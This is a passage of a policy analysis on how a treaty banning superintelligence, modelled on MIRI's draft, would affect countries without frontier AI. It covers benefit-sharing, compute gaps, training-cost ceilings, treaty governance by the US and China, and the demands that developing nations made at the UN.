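Benefit-sharing may also be intractable, because it would require governments and companies to give up money, and few have kept promises to do so. The UN's target for foreign aid is 0.7% of national income, and only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded it in 2023. Even a generous gift of chips would achieve little in a place without electricity or internet access. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and narrow applications for health or farming, which are useful in any case. A ban would remove one obstacle, since companies could no longer say they needed every dollar for the next training run. Negotiators could also write the contributions into the treaty and have it take effect only after the first payments. Those commitments would be harder to ignore than an aid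 target, though the richest members could still stop paying later.

The danger of misuse is harder to dismiss. A model that helps a clinic might also help someone design a pathogen, and poorer countries often have fewer resources to deal with an outbreak. The report proposes matching the safeguards to what is being shared. Cloud companies can check what kind of work their customers are running, and developers can offer a model through an interface that limits what users do with it. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models for download in tiers, more openly if they have proved safe and less openly if there is a credible threat of misuse. This would let governments share a crop-advice model freely while keeping a model with advanced biological skills on supervised servers.

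Leading states may have strategic reasons not to share the benefits of AI. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips, with help from Japan and the Netherlands, and Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most to national power. They also argue that strategic interests sometimes favour sharing, because a government may want foreign customers to depend on its own companies rather than a rival's. If a ban ended the race to superintelligence, exported chips would also be less likely to help a rival build it first. But the United States and China would still compete for influence, and each might offer its best terms to friendly governments, whether or not their countries were poor.

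Benefit-sharing could become coercive if a powerful state restricted a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offered to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Some proposals come close to this. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an international agency that would both promote access to AI and monitor safety. Only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. The danger may justify such a rule, but a country that can buy those chips today would lose that access and have to meet the agency's standards to regain it. Dennis and colleagues respond that recipients should help design the arrangements and that donors should make commitments others can hold them to. They don't address the hardest part, which is who could hold the United States or China to such commitments.

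### Sharing chips and sharing access

A ban makes it much harder to choose between sharing resources and sharing access. Chips and skills give a country some independence, but it would also need them to break the ban. Giving it access to a model on another party's servers puts the ban at less risk, but that party can cut off the access.

A donation of chips large enough to run a national health service's AI could also support a forbidden training run. By the draft's figures, a cluster of 100 H100 chips, used efficiently, would take about 117 days to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. A thousand chips would take 12 days, and ten thousand just over one. Sharing skills poses a similar problem, because an engineer who can adapt a large model already knows a good deal about training one.

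This risk is easy to exaggerate. The drafters set the ceiling below the level at which they expect models trained with current algorithms to be dangerous. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach that ceiling in under three hours, and most such centres would still be in the leading countries. Moving a thousand chips from Virginia to Nairobi wouldn't increase the world's computing power, but it would give inspectors another site to watch and another government the chance to seize the chips. The danger therefore depends more on the number of sites and who controls them than on how many chips a poor country receives.

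Hosted access has the opposite problem. Suppose a country's clinics come to rely on a model that runs in the United States, and its government then quarrels with Washington about fishing rights or a vote at the UN. The clinics could lose their diagnostic tool overnight. Dennis and colleagues warn that if a donor withdraws benefits that people have planned around, the recipients may be worse off than if they had never received them. Even chips on a country's own soil wouldn't solve this completely, because the verification methods in MIRI's draft include remote controls that would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance.

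One partial solution is for a coalition to give a country a copy of a model and a cluster of chips joined by slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does. Scher and colleagues point out that such a cluster can run models but can't practically train large ones. The country could then keep its clinics running if a foreign company cut off its account, although it would still need replacement chips every few years and could still face a remote shutdown. Better training methods might make slow connections less of a barrier, which is another reason the drafters want to restrict research on those methods.

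Countries with frontier AI could also come to depend on countries without it. Scher and colleagues mention the option of discouraging withdrawal from the treaty by moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left. They present this as a security measure, but it could also serve as benefit-sharing. A country that hosted American and Chinese data centres would earn rent and gain bargaining power. It would also need to be strong enough to resist pressure from the data centres' owners, which rules out many of the poorest countries.

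### A package for one country

Marenda is an invented low-income country with 20 million people and an average income of $900 a year, so its national income is $18 billion. It has no AI companies and no large data centre. A coalition might offer it the following package for as long as the ban lasts. The costs are rough guesses, except for the chips, which are priced like H100s in 2025.

| Item | Cost per year |
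|---|---:|
| 256 AI chips with slow connections, replaced every four years | $2 million |
| Building, electricity and staff for the chips | $2 million |
| Credits for stronger models hosted abroad | $6 million |
| Training in how to adapt and use existing models | $5 million |
| Power and internet for rural clinics and schools | $40 million |
| Cash grants to poor households | $45 million |
| **Total** | **$100 million** |

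The AI itself is a small part of the total cost. If each chip produced 1,000 fragments of text a second, the cluster could generate about 1,100 fragments a day for every person in Marenda, or very roughly 800 words. That would be plenty for medical and farming advice. The same chips could reach the treaty's ceiling in about 46 days if they were connected normally, so inspectors would want to check the cables.

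Whether $100 million is enough compensation depends on how much income Marenda would lose because of the ban. If the ban left national income 1% lower than it would have been without it, the annual loss would be $180 million, and the package would cover a little over half of it. If the loss were 0.2%, or $36 million, the package would be worth nearly three times as much. The loss can only be forecast, because nobody can know what AI would have done without the ban. Marenda's government might sensibly ask for a review every few years instead of accepting one estimate for decades.

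The package is much too generous as an inducement. Marenda has no chips or factories, so its refusal would do little harm unless a company moved a forbidden laboratory there. Paying its monitoring costs and providing the small cluster might be enough to get it to sign. A coalition that wanted the most security for its money would spend the other $90 million or so on a country with large data centres.

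If the package is judged as a duty, it is a modest start. Suppose 8 million people in Marenda live, on average, $1 a day below a decent minimum. Bringing them up to that minimum would cost about $2.9 billion a year, 29 times the whole package. It would be unreasonable to expect an AI treaty to pay for all of that, and negotiators might never finish if they tried to make it do so.

The conditions on the payments would matter as well as the amount. A coalition would stop paying an inducement if Marenda left the treaty, but villagers would still need electricity in their clinics. If rich countries owe that help, they should pay for the clinics and cash grants through ordinary aid, so that a dispute over chip inspections doesn't cut off the money. The treaty's fund could then pay for the cluster, the credits and the training.

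## Would a ban widen, preserve or narrow the gap between countries?

How much a country like Marenda could fairly ask for depends partly on whether a ban would narrow or widen the gap between it and the leading countries. The ceiling, the level of computation or capability above which a ban forbids new systems, would mostly determine this. A low ceiling would stop the leading companies at a point many other countries can afford to reach, while a high one would let them pull further ahead, perhaps for years, before it stopped anybody. Under either ceiling, the leaders would keep their chips, staff and existing models.

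### The gap in 2026

The gap is widest in computing power. Epoch AI's data collection *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. All other countries share the remaining 18%. The American share of new computing power is rising, and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are slower models, partly because of American export controls. Smuggling makes the Chinese figures uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total.

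A 2025 University of Oxford study by Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries, while more than 150 had virtually no AI computing power on their own soil, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Even the figure of 32 overstates how many countries control such computing power, because American companies operate 87 of the 132 hubs counted in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The study covered only nine large cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe, so it would have missed government supercomputers and smaller local companies.

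Broader measures of computing capacity show a similar gap. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of a 2025 report, finds that high-income countries have 77% of the capacity in data centres that rent out space, and low-income countries less than 0.1%. Middle-income countries other than China and India produce 15% of the world's output but have 1% of the capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers.

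Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026). These figures exclude government money, which matters more in China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong. The United States also has the most AI researchers and developers, although the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per capita.

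Cloud purchases give a rough idea of which countries use computing power located elsewhere. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. In 2023, high-income countries bought 84% of those American exports, upper-middle-income countries 14% and lower-middle-income countries 2%, while the share of low-income countries rounded to zero. These figures are an imperfect guide to AI use because they include ordinary business software, and because people can use a free chatbot without their country buying much cloud computing.

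The gap in model quality is much narrower. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, even though China has received only about a seventh as much computing power. The best downloadable models are Chinese and trail the frontier by some months, so a hospital in Nairobi can use a fairly recent model even though nobody in Kenya could have trained it. A ban could therefore widen the gap in one respect and narrow it in another.

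### What it costs to reach a low ceiling

MIRI's draft sets its ceiling for new models at 10^24 FLOP. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, but real training runs might use about 40% of that, or 396 trillion. At that rate, reaching the ceiling takes roughly 700,000 chip-hours. The table assumes a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, though prices vary a lot between providers. At $2 or $4, the costs would be a third lower or higher.

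| Ceiling in FLOP | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Time with 10,000 H100s |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^24 | 700,000 | $2.1 million | 3 days |
| 10^25 | 7 million | $21 million | 29 days |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $210 million | 10 months |
| 10^27 | 700 million | $2.1 billion | 8 years |

These figures are consistent with Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*, which puts the cost of training with 10^23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. They also match the earlier estimate based on DeepSeek-V3 and, like it, cover only the chips. Prices could rise too, since demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). But even if the full cost were five times the rental bill, a model at MIRI's ceiling would cost around $10 million, which most governments could afford.

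A low ceiling also makes a huge stock of chips much less useful for training. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If three-quarters of that is in the United States, American chips could perform 10^24 operations in a little over three minutes, while a country with 1,000 H100s would need 29 days. Both countries would have to stop there, but without a ceiling the United States could spend those 29 days training a model thousands of times larger.

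Very small clusters would still be too slow. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second, so they need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues got the shorter times given earlier, a week and two years, because they assume an 8-bit format, which doubles the theoretical speed, and that the chips run at 50% of that speed rather than 40%.

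Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that starts far behind, then acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit, putting it roughly level with the leading signatories. He gives this as a reason to let signatories withdraw at four months' notice, so that they have time to stay ahead. A low limit would thus narrow the gap in what countries can train, and the leaders might leave the treaty for that reason.

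Governments can already spend $2 million on a training run, yet very few notable models come from outside the United States and China. Epoch AI, which compiles the list that Stanford HAI uses, selects models partly for advancing the state of the art, so it probably misses some national projects, but cost still can't be the only obstacle. A modest national model also goes out of date within months, and a ban would remove that obstacle. Under a low ceiling, a good model could stay useful for decades, so a government would have more reason to pay for one.

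### What equal limits leave unequal

A country that trained its own model at the ceiling would still need chips to run it, so two countries with identical models could get very different results from them. More chips let a country serve more users and can also improve the answers, because recent models do better on hard problems when they use more computation. If the United States has three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, it has about one H100-equivalent for every 27 residents. Marenda's 256 chips would give it one for every 78,000.

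Many American chips serve customers abroad, though, and computing power is easy to trade across borders. Location still matters, according to the OECD, because a nearby data centre responds faster and can bring jobs and investment. Control matters too. Lacina Koné, who heads the digital policy body Smart Africa, was worried about Africa's digital sovereignty. "It’s not merely a hardware problem," he said in an article carried by the NZ Herald. American and Chinese law can apply to data centres that the two countries' companies run abroad, so a hub in Johannesburg isn't necessarily under South African control.

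A halt to frontier training would leave most of this industry in place. Epoch AI found that the leading AI developers use only a minority of the world's AI computing power, and that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's total, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Those companies could keep renting out their chips and running existing models.

MIRI's draft allows a cap on chip production, which would make the present distribution of chips harder to change. World computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 each year since 2022, so if the trend continues, today's chips will provide less than a third of next year's capacity. While capacity grows that fast, a newcomer's share depends mainly on how many new chips it buys.

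Suppose poorer countries have 5% of the world's AI chips and start buying 20% of all new ones (invented figures). With capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, they would have about 15% after one year. If factories only replaced the quarter of chips that wore out each year, this would take four years. At present, fast growth widens the gap, because the United States is buying a larger share of new chips than it already has. A cap would therefore slow the widening, but also any later attempt to catch up.

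China might gain the most from the draft treaty's trade rules. Members would by default approve sales of AI chips to one another, while the United States now restricts such sales to China. The rule wouldn't oblige anyone to sell, but it would weaken the security argument for the current controls, since inspectors would be monitoring the chips. If the United States then eased those controls, the gap between the two strongest countries could close while most others stayed where they were.

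Equal computation does not produce equal models either, because some developers have better training methods. The draft assumes that better methods triple what developers can get from the same computation each year. At that rate, a company with two years of secret improvements would get as much from 10^24 FLOP as a newcomer would from 9 × 10^24. Developers keep many of these methods secret, and they released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. The draft would make it illegal for the newcomer to rediscover some of these methods.

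One of the draft's safety rules might reduce this advantage. Training runs that need approval could use only methods on a list kept by the treaty's technical body. If the list described each method well enough for others to apply it, companies would have to give up their secrets or stop using them in large runs. If it only named the methods, the companies that already understood them would keep their lead.

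Better data can make up for some of a shortage of chips. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly documented American model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer numerical weights, thanks to careful selection and cleaning of its training data. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 32 billion weights can train on about five trillion fragments of text before it reaches MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The example suggests that a skilled team could do a lot below that ceiling, though a few benchmarks don't establish that two models are equally useful. However, MIRI's draft would apply its list of approved techniques to data selection too, so a team in Hanoi that invented a better way to filter Vietnamese text might need permission to use it in a large run.

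### Models trained before the ban

MIRI's draft would let owners keep running the models they already have, including the dozens trained above the ceiling for new ones. The models above the ceiling could become more valuable, because nobody would be allowed to train new ones like them.

Nobody could take back the models that people have already downloaded, but a treaty could require owners to shut down models that run only on their own servers, or to put them under shared control. The most valuable models of 2026 mostly run only on their owners' servers, so permission to keep using existing models protects the leaders' strongest assets.

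Without limits on research, this advantage would fade. If methods kept improving at the assumed rate, a latecomer using 10^24 FLOP could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP after a little over four years. The draft's research limits, which make the ban effective, would prevent this and so protect old models from new competitors.

Downloadable models such as gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, offset much of this because latecomers could keep adapting them. The draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training, and using all of it would cost about $210,000 at the assumed rental price. The owner of a secret model would face the same limit.

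Downloads can't provide the last few months of progress before the ban. As long as companies keep improving and releasing models, a country with a seven-month lag gets each new ability seven months late. If development stopped, the lag could not grow, but the country would never get the abilities that appeared in the final seven months unless the owner released the model. That might be a great loss if the abilities included designing medicines, but not if they amounted to a slightly better writing style.

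A small lead in quality may also be worth a lot of money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though Chinese models are only months behind. Many things could explain this, including lower prices in China and the habit of giving models away. But the owners of the best models might keep earning most of the money for as long as a ban lasted.

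If companies knew they could keep any model they had trained before the rules took effect, they would have a strong reason to finish their largest runs first and keep the results secret. In 2025 they already offered 45 of the 95 notable models only through a programming interface, without releasing the weights. Negotiators could reduce the incentive by letting companies keep only models finished before the talks began. This would be fairer to latecomers and safer, but inspectors would have to establish when each model was trained.

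If negotiators judged that the strongest existing models could already automate much of AI research, then under the draft's reasoning they would have to control the running of those models. Switching the models off for everyone would narrow the gap, but whatever good they did would be lost. Allowing them only at a few approved sites would probably widen it, since most suitable sites are in the leading countries.

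### What happens under a high ceiling

A ban that covered only superintelligence would let the leading countries' AI industries keep growing until someone came close to building it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of the country's GDP. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

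The countries without frontier AI would then divide by wealth. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $2.1 billion in chip rental, which Germany or Japan could pay if their governments thought it worthwhile. Marenda would have to spend nearly 12% of its national income. The same rule would apply to all three countries, but Marenda would in effect be too poor to do such a run whatever the rule allowed.

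A fixed ceiling on ability might still help latecomers eventually. The leaders would have to stop when they reached it, while the cost of reaching it kept falling for everyone else. If that cost fell threefold each year, an ability that cost $2.1 billion to train would cost $2.1 million a little over six years later. The gap between countries' models would first widen and then narrow, provided that the ban allowed research on cheaper training.

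This would not work if the ceiling kept rising. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that they show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Finke likewise envisages raising a limit on computation in steps. This may well make sense for safety, because people can learn from each stage. But every increase would first benefit whoever already had the chips and staff to use it, so a latecomer that had just reached one limit would find the leaders on their way to the next.

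### Compared with a future without a ban

The next table compares these possibilities for a hypothetical leader and latecomer. It shows the computation used to train each country's largest model, assuming the latecomer can raise its spending on a training run from about $210,000 to $2.1 million.

| Situation | Leader | Latecomer | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^23 | 1,000 |
| Low ceiling, old models kept | 10^26 | 10^24 | 100 |
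| Low ceiling, old models switched off | 10^24 | 10^24 | 1 |
| High ceiling of 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^24 | 1,000 |
| No ban, several years later | 10^28 | 10^24 | 10,000 |

On these numbers, a low ceiling narrows the gap, a high ceiling preserves it, and having no ban widens it. Ability grows far more slowly than computation, so a ratio of 1,000 doesn't make one model 1,000 times better. But the latecomer can also download a model. If the best one available today took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the ratio is only 20. It stays at 20 under a low ceiling that lets countries keep old models, because the downloaded model is better than any the treaty would let the latecomer train. If companies kept releasing models at the same relative distance from the frontier, the ratio would also be 20 under a high ceiling or without a ban.

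For countries that rely on downloading free models, the effect of a ban depends mainly on whether those models keep up with the frontier. If they stay within months of it, a low ceiling would do little to bring these countries closer to the leaders, and they would lose the improvements that future releases would have brought. If the lag grows to several years, or companies stop offering their best models for download, a ban looks much better for these countries.

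Chip trends suggest the gap would widen without a ban. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. If even China falls further behind, smaller countries are unlikely to catch up. But the Carnegie Endowment calls the American lead fragile, because power grids, permits and political opposition are slowing construction in the United States while China tries to catch up. The share of new chips going to other countries has been falling so far, and whether it keeps falling over the next few years would show which tendency is stronger.

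Evidence about how well AI works in use would matter more to most poor people than evidence about chips. Researchers could give some clinics or farmers the newest model and others a downloadable model that was two years old, then compare the results. If health outcomes and harvests were similar, a permanent lead at the frontier would do these countries little harm, at least for ordinary uses. If the newer model did much better, leaving the best models with a few owners for decades would do serious harm, and the treaty should then have a strong reason to include access to them.

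A government could also test how much it would gain from a low ceiling by training a model of that size now. If Vietnam or Nigeria spent $10 million and got a model its schools preferred to a free Chinese one, the right to train up to 10^24 FLOP would be worth having. If the schools preferred the free model, the right would be useful mainly if the country lost access to that model.

If a low ceiling narrowed the gap, it would do so mostly by holding the leaders back. That would reassure a government that fears domination by a superpower, but it would not by itself make anyone in a poorer country better off. Some countries would also gain more than others. China could benefit from easier trade in chips, and rich countries without frontier AI could train good models up to the limit almost at once. Malawi would first need engineers, electricity and a use for the models.

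## Who would run the ban, and what governments without frontier AI have asked for

How a ban affects the gap between countries depends on where it sets the limit on AI. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would at first have the power to move that limit. Every member would make the same promise not to build superintelligence, but these two countries would decide what the promise covered and when it ended. Governments without frontier AI have said a good deal about who should control AI, but rarely about a ban.

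### Who decides under MIRI's draft

The draft sets up a Coalition Technical Body to track chips, review training runs and classify research, with an Executive Council above it. The Council adopts the budget, sets policy, and can appoint and recall the technical body's Director-General. It starts with two members, the United States and China. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The Council may invite other countries to its debates, but they can't vote.

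Suppose the University of Nairobi wants to train a Swahili model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the threshold for approval. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China would have to approve the run. Either country could refuse or demand changes, and the article on training doesn't require it to give a reason. Kenya could complain through the treaty's dispute procedure, but the complaint would eventually go to the Council, where the country that refused has a veto.

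This rule is also equal on paper, because an American university would need Chinese approval for the same run. But if one superpower refuses unreasonably, the other can refuse its requests in return. Kenya can't do that, because nobody needs its approval. The article also names the two countries instead of referring to the Council's members, so if Brazil joined the Council, it would still have no inspector at these sites unless the Council amended the article.

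The rules on suspected cheating are more lopsided. Any member can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspicious site, but the inspection goes ahead only if the whole Council agrees. The United States could therefore block an inspection of an American data centre. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it, and the country under suspicion has no vote. The United States and China could at least check on each other, because the draft provides for each to run its own verification effort and entitles both, but no other member, to everything the technical body learns.

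Every member does, however, send a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict or ban. This could be the treaty's most useful seat for Vietnam, whose universities may want to work on cheaper training. The Council can still veto the division's changes.

The Council can also amend the treaty by consensus, without other members' approval. Those members can recommend changes, which the Council must consider but need not adopt, and they can attend a review conference every three years. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids different things to different members, but it gives ordinary members more control over its text. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all members, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and it binds only the countries that ratify it.

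A government that disliked an amendment to MIRI's treaty could withdraw, but it would have to give up its advanced chipmaking machines and large chip clusters. The same terms would apply to the United States and China, though it is hard to see who would make either comply.

### States that stay outside

Under the draft, only members may own or run AI chips that could lead to a superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone else. They would also need authorisation to sell a non-member any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the main processors in modern phones and laptops. A country that stayed out could therefore have trouble getting parts for electronics unrelated to superintelligence.

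Non-members could still rent monitored chips over the internet and use other countries' models, so a poor country that stayed out would not immediately lose its chatbots. But Scher and colleagues mention cutting off both kinds of access as a possible further step. A government deciding whether to join would have to consider that possibility as well as the initial rules.

A treaty normally binds only the states that accept it. Export controls don't break this principle, since countries may generally choose what to sell and to whom, but the use of force is harder to reconcile with it. The draft lets any member act against a state inside or outside the treaty if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build a superintelligence, using measures that range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the United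 Nations Charter, but the Charter mentions that right only in connection with an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how early a state may act. As safeguards, the draft requires the attacker to explain its actions publicly and to stop once the threat is gone, and forbids it to seize territory or overthrow a government.

This article gives Kenya the same right to disable a data centre in Virginia as it gives the United States to disable one in Nairobi, but the United States is much better able to use that right. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but it could not find that the United States had misused the right unless the United States agreed.

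Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so the treaty would depend heavily on it, but it is not a member of the United Nations and could not easily sign. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow the rules through a separate arrangement, as it already does with nuclear inspections. Taiwan would then have no vote in the treaty.

### Why MIRI wants a small council

MIRI favors a small council partly because no agreement to halt AI would work without the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to have an outsized say in any such treaty, whatever its terms. They also want the treaty to adapt quickly, which is easier when few governments have to agree. And because the two countries distrust each other, each would need to verify the other's compliance itself.

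The Council could add members. Scher and colleagues deliberately leave its membership to the negotiators, and they expect other countries with significant power or particular leverage over AI to join. That would help the Netherlands, which has the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and perhaps South Korea, which makes much of the memory that AI chips need. It wouldn't obviously help any poor country. Scher and colleagues say the Council emulates the IAEA's board, which oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members from every region of the world.

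They also sketch a path to the treaty, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. In it, the United States and China first exchange information, then lead the negotiations and test the inspection methods on each other. Other countries join along the way, using reporting formats the first two have already worked out. This is a practical way to start, but the later a government joined, the less of the text it could influence.

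Some object that two governments would permanently rank above the rest, contrary to sovereign equality. This is a fairly weak legal objection, because states can consent to unequal bodies, and nearly all have accepted a Security Council with five permanent members that hold vetoes. Even so, amending the United Nations Charter requires the agreement of two-thirds of all members, including those five. MIRI's draft would concentrate power more than either the Charter or the Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

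The moral version of the objection is stronger because, under it, each special power needs a justification that other states could accept. The United States and China's power to check on each other is easy to defend, since they have most of the chips and so the best chance of cheating on a large scale. The need for speed is a good reason for quick changes to technical limits, but the Director-General can already make urgent changes immediately, and these last thirty days without the Council's approval. Speed doesn't justify letting two governments rewrite the rest of the treaty, and it is an even weaker reason to let them decide between themselves when to end a ban that has lasted for decades.

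Adding members to the Council could make it unworkable if every member had a veto. If each member independently supported a sensible change 95% of the time, two members would both agree in about 90% of cases, but fifteen would all agree in only 46%. It might be better to keep just the two superpowers' vetoes and also require a majority of all members for amendments that aren't urgent. Kenya could not then block a change by itself, and the superpowers could not pass a non-urgent amendment that most members opposed.

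### Ending the ban

MIRI's draft has no expiry date and no formal test for lifting the ban. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions besides a good record in alignment research, including established agreement that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. None of these conditions is in the treaty's articles. The technical body can raise the ceiling if neither Council member objects, so two governments could in effect end the ban by allowing a higher ceiling.

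Countries without frontier AI have a lot at stake in that decision, because whoever has the most chips and skilled people when the ceiling rises will start ahead. If it rose from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP with chips distributed as they are in 2026, all the chips in the United States could together reach the new limit in about 55 hours, at the speeds assumed earlier. Nobody would use them all for one training run, but 1% of them would need less than eight months. A country with 10,000 H100s would need eight years. Even if a low ceiling kept countries' new models equal for decades, the old gap could return within a year of the ceiling rising.

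After a 30-year ban, the leading countries might not be the ones that lead today. Chips wear out in a few years and researchers retire, so the lead would go to whichever countries had kept their chip factories, data centres and universities going. The treaty would also affect who leads, since the Council could refuse a country the machines for its first chip factory. A country without frontier AI therefore has good reason to settle the terms for ending the ban before it signs, while other governments still want its signature. It could ask for the ceiling to rise in small steps, or for a shared project to do the first larger training runs.

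Finke studied this problem in a paper for a July 2026 workshop. He looked at how earlier agreements end, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. These agreements mostly cover what happens when one country wants to leave. Finke proposes that a limit on AI training should last five years. A new organisation would spend that time working out the conditions for relaxing the limit, which would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The signatories would then have to agree on those conditions. If they couldn't, they might extend the limit by two years or end it.

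Under MIRI's draft, the ban continues if the Council can't agree to lift it. Under Finke's plan, extending the limit requires agreement, so a powerful signatory could let it lapse by refusing. A government that mostly fears extinction should prefer MIRI's rule, and one that mostly fears staying behind permanently might prefer Finke's. But a short fixed term could also hurt latecomers. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse could use the remaining time to prepare, and those with the most money and chips could prepare best.

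He also expects people to manipulate whatever conditions the signatories choose. AI companies would work hard to meet them whether or not the danger had passed. Others might try to keep the limit in place after AI had become safe. For example, a company that earned a lot from an old model would benefit from the limit because it would stop anyone from training a better one.

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign. These 33 countries have a little under 30% of the world's people, and none is in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Albania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Türkiye are the only poorer countries among them, by the World Bank's classification of July 2025. Finke calls the assumption pessimistic and thinks it more likely that every state able to host frontier AI would sign. This would bring in Japan and perhaps India, but Malawi's signature still wouldn't be needed.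 He also writes that the important risks threaten all of humanity, so most of the people exposed to a mistaken decision to lift the limit would live in countries that had no part in the decision.

### Whose buy-in would count

The Statement on Superintelligence might fix this, since it calls for "strong public buy-in" before anyone lifts the prohibition. On the narrowest reading, only the public of the country building the system has to approve, so American voters could accept a risk on behalf of Kenyans. Finke cites surveys suggesting that people in the United States and Britain would support limits on AI, but notes that data from most countries is sparse.

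Majorities in every country that could build superintelligence might favor lifting the ban even if most of humanity opposed it. Suppose 60% of people in rich countries and China want to lift the ban, and 40% of people in poorer countries do. Poorer countries have about two-thirds of the world's population, so worldwide support would be roughly 47%. If the percentages were reversed, most of humanity would want to lift the ban, but most people in rich countries and China would not.

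Nobody has ever held a global referendum, and many governments don't hold free votes at home. A more realistic test of public buy-in would be approval by a majority of countries that together contain a majority of the world's people. The European Union passes most of its laws under a similar rule, with higher thresholds. Governments of poorer countries could then block an early launch if they voted together. Governments don't always want what their people want, but this test would come much closer to public buy-in than an agreement between the United States and China.

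### What governments said at the United Nations

Governments without frontier AI talk about AI far more than they used to. At the United Nations meetings in New York in September 2026, Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had raised AI there that year, up from five four years earlier, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dunya News. The 128 delegations amount to about two-thirds of the UN's 193 members. The figure shows interest, but the delegations may have wanted anything from cheaper chatbots to a moratorium.

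Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told a Security Council session on AI that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards that they had little part in writing. Under MIRI's draft, her country would be in almost exactly that position. Rahman asked who designs AI, who benefits from it, who bears its risks and who answers for the harm, and an equal ban deals mainly with the risks.

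António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, compared AI with climate change and said that developing nations should have an equal voice on both. The comparison supports his point because every member has a seat at the climate negotiations, and small countries have used theirs to win things that richer ones didn't want to give. But Vanuatu proposed a fund for climate damage in 1991, and governments didn't agree to create one until 2022. That delay gives MIRI an argument, since someone who expects superintelligence within a few years will not want to wait three decades for a treaty. However, countries could have an equal voice without each having a veto, and a majority vote could be much faster.

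The United States, one of the two countries that MIRI's plan depends on, wasn't interested in either approach. Dunya News reports that President Trump dismissed concerns about the risks of AI as a "hoax".

Two months earlier, the United Nations had held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) includes interviews with both from before the meeting. Estonia's Rein Tammsaar pointed out that frontier developers are concentrated in two countries, and said developing countries worried that AI was moving so fast they might never catch up. El Salvador's Egriselda López stressed that some countries were still struggling with internet connections and basic public infrastructure.

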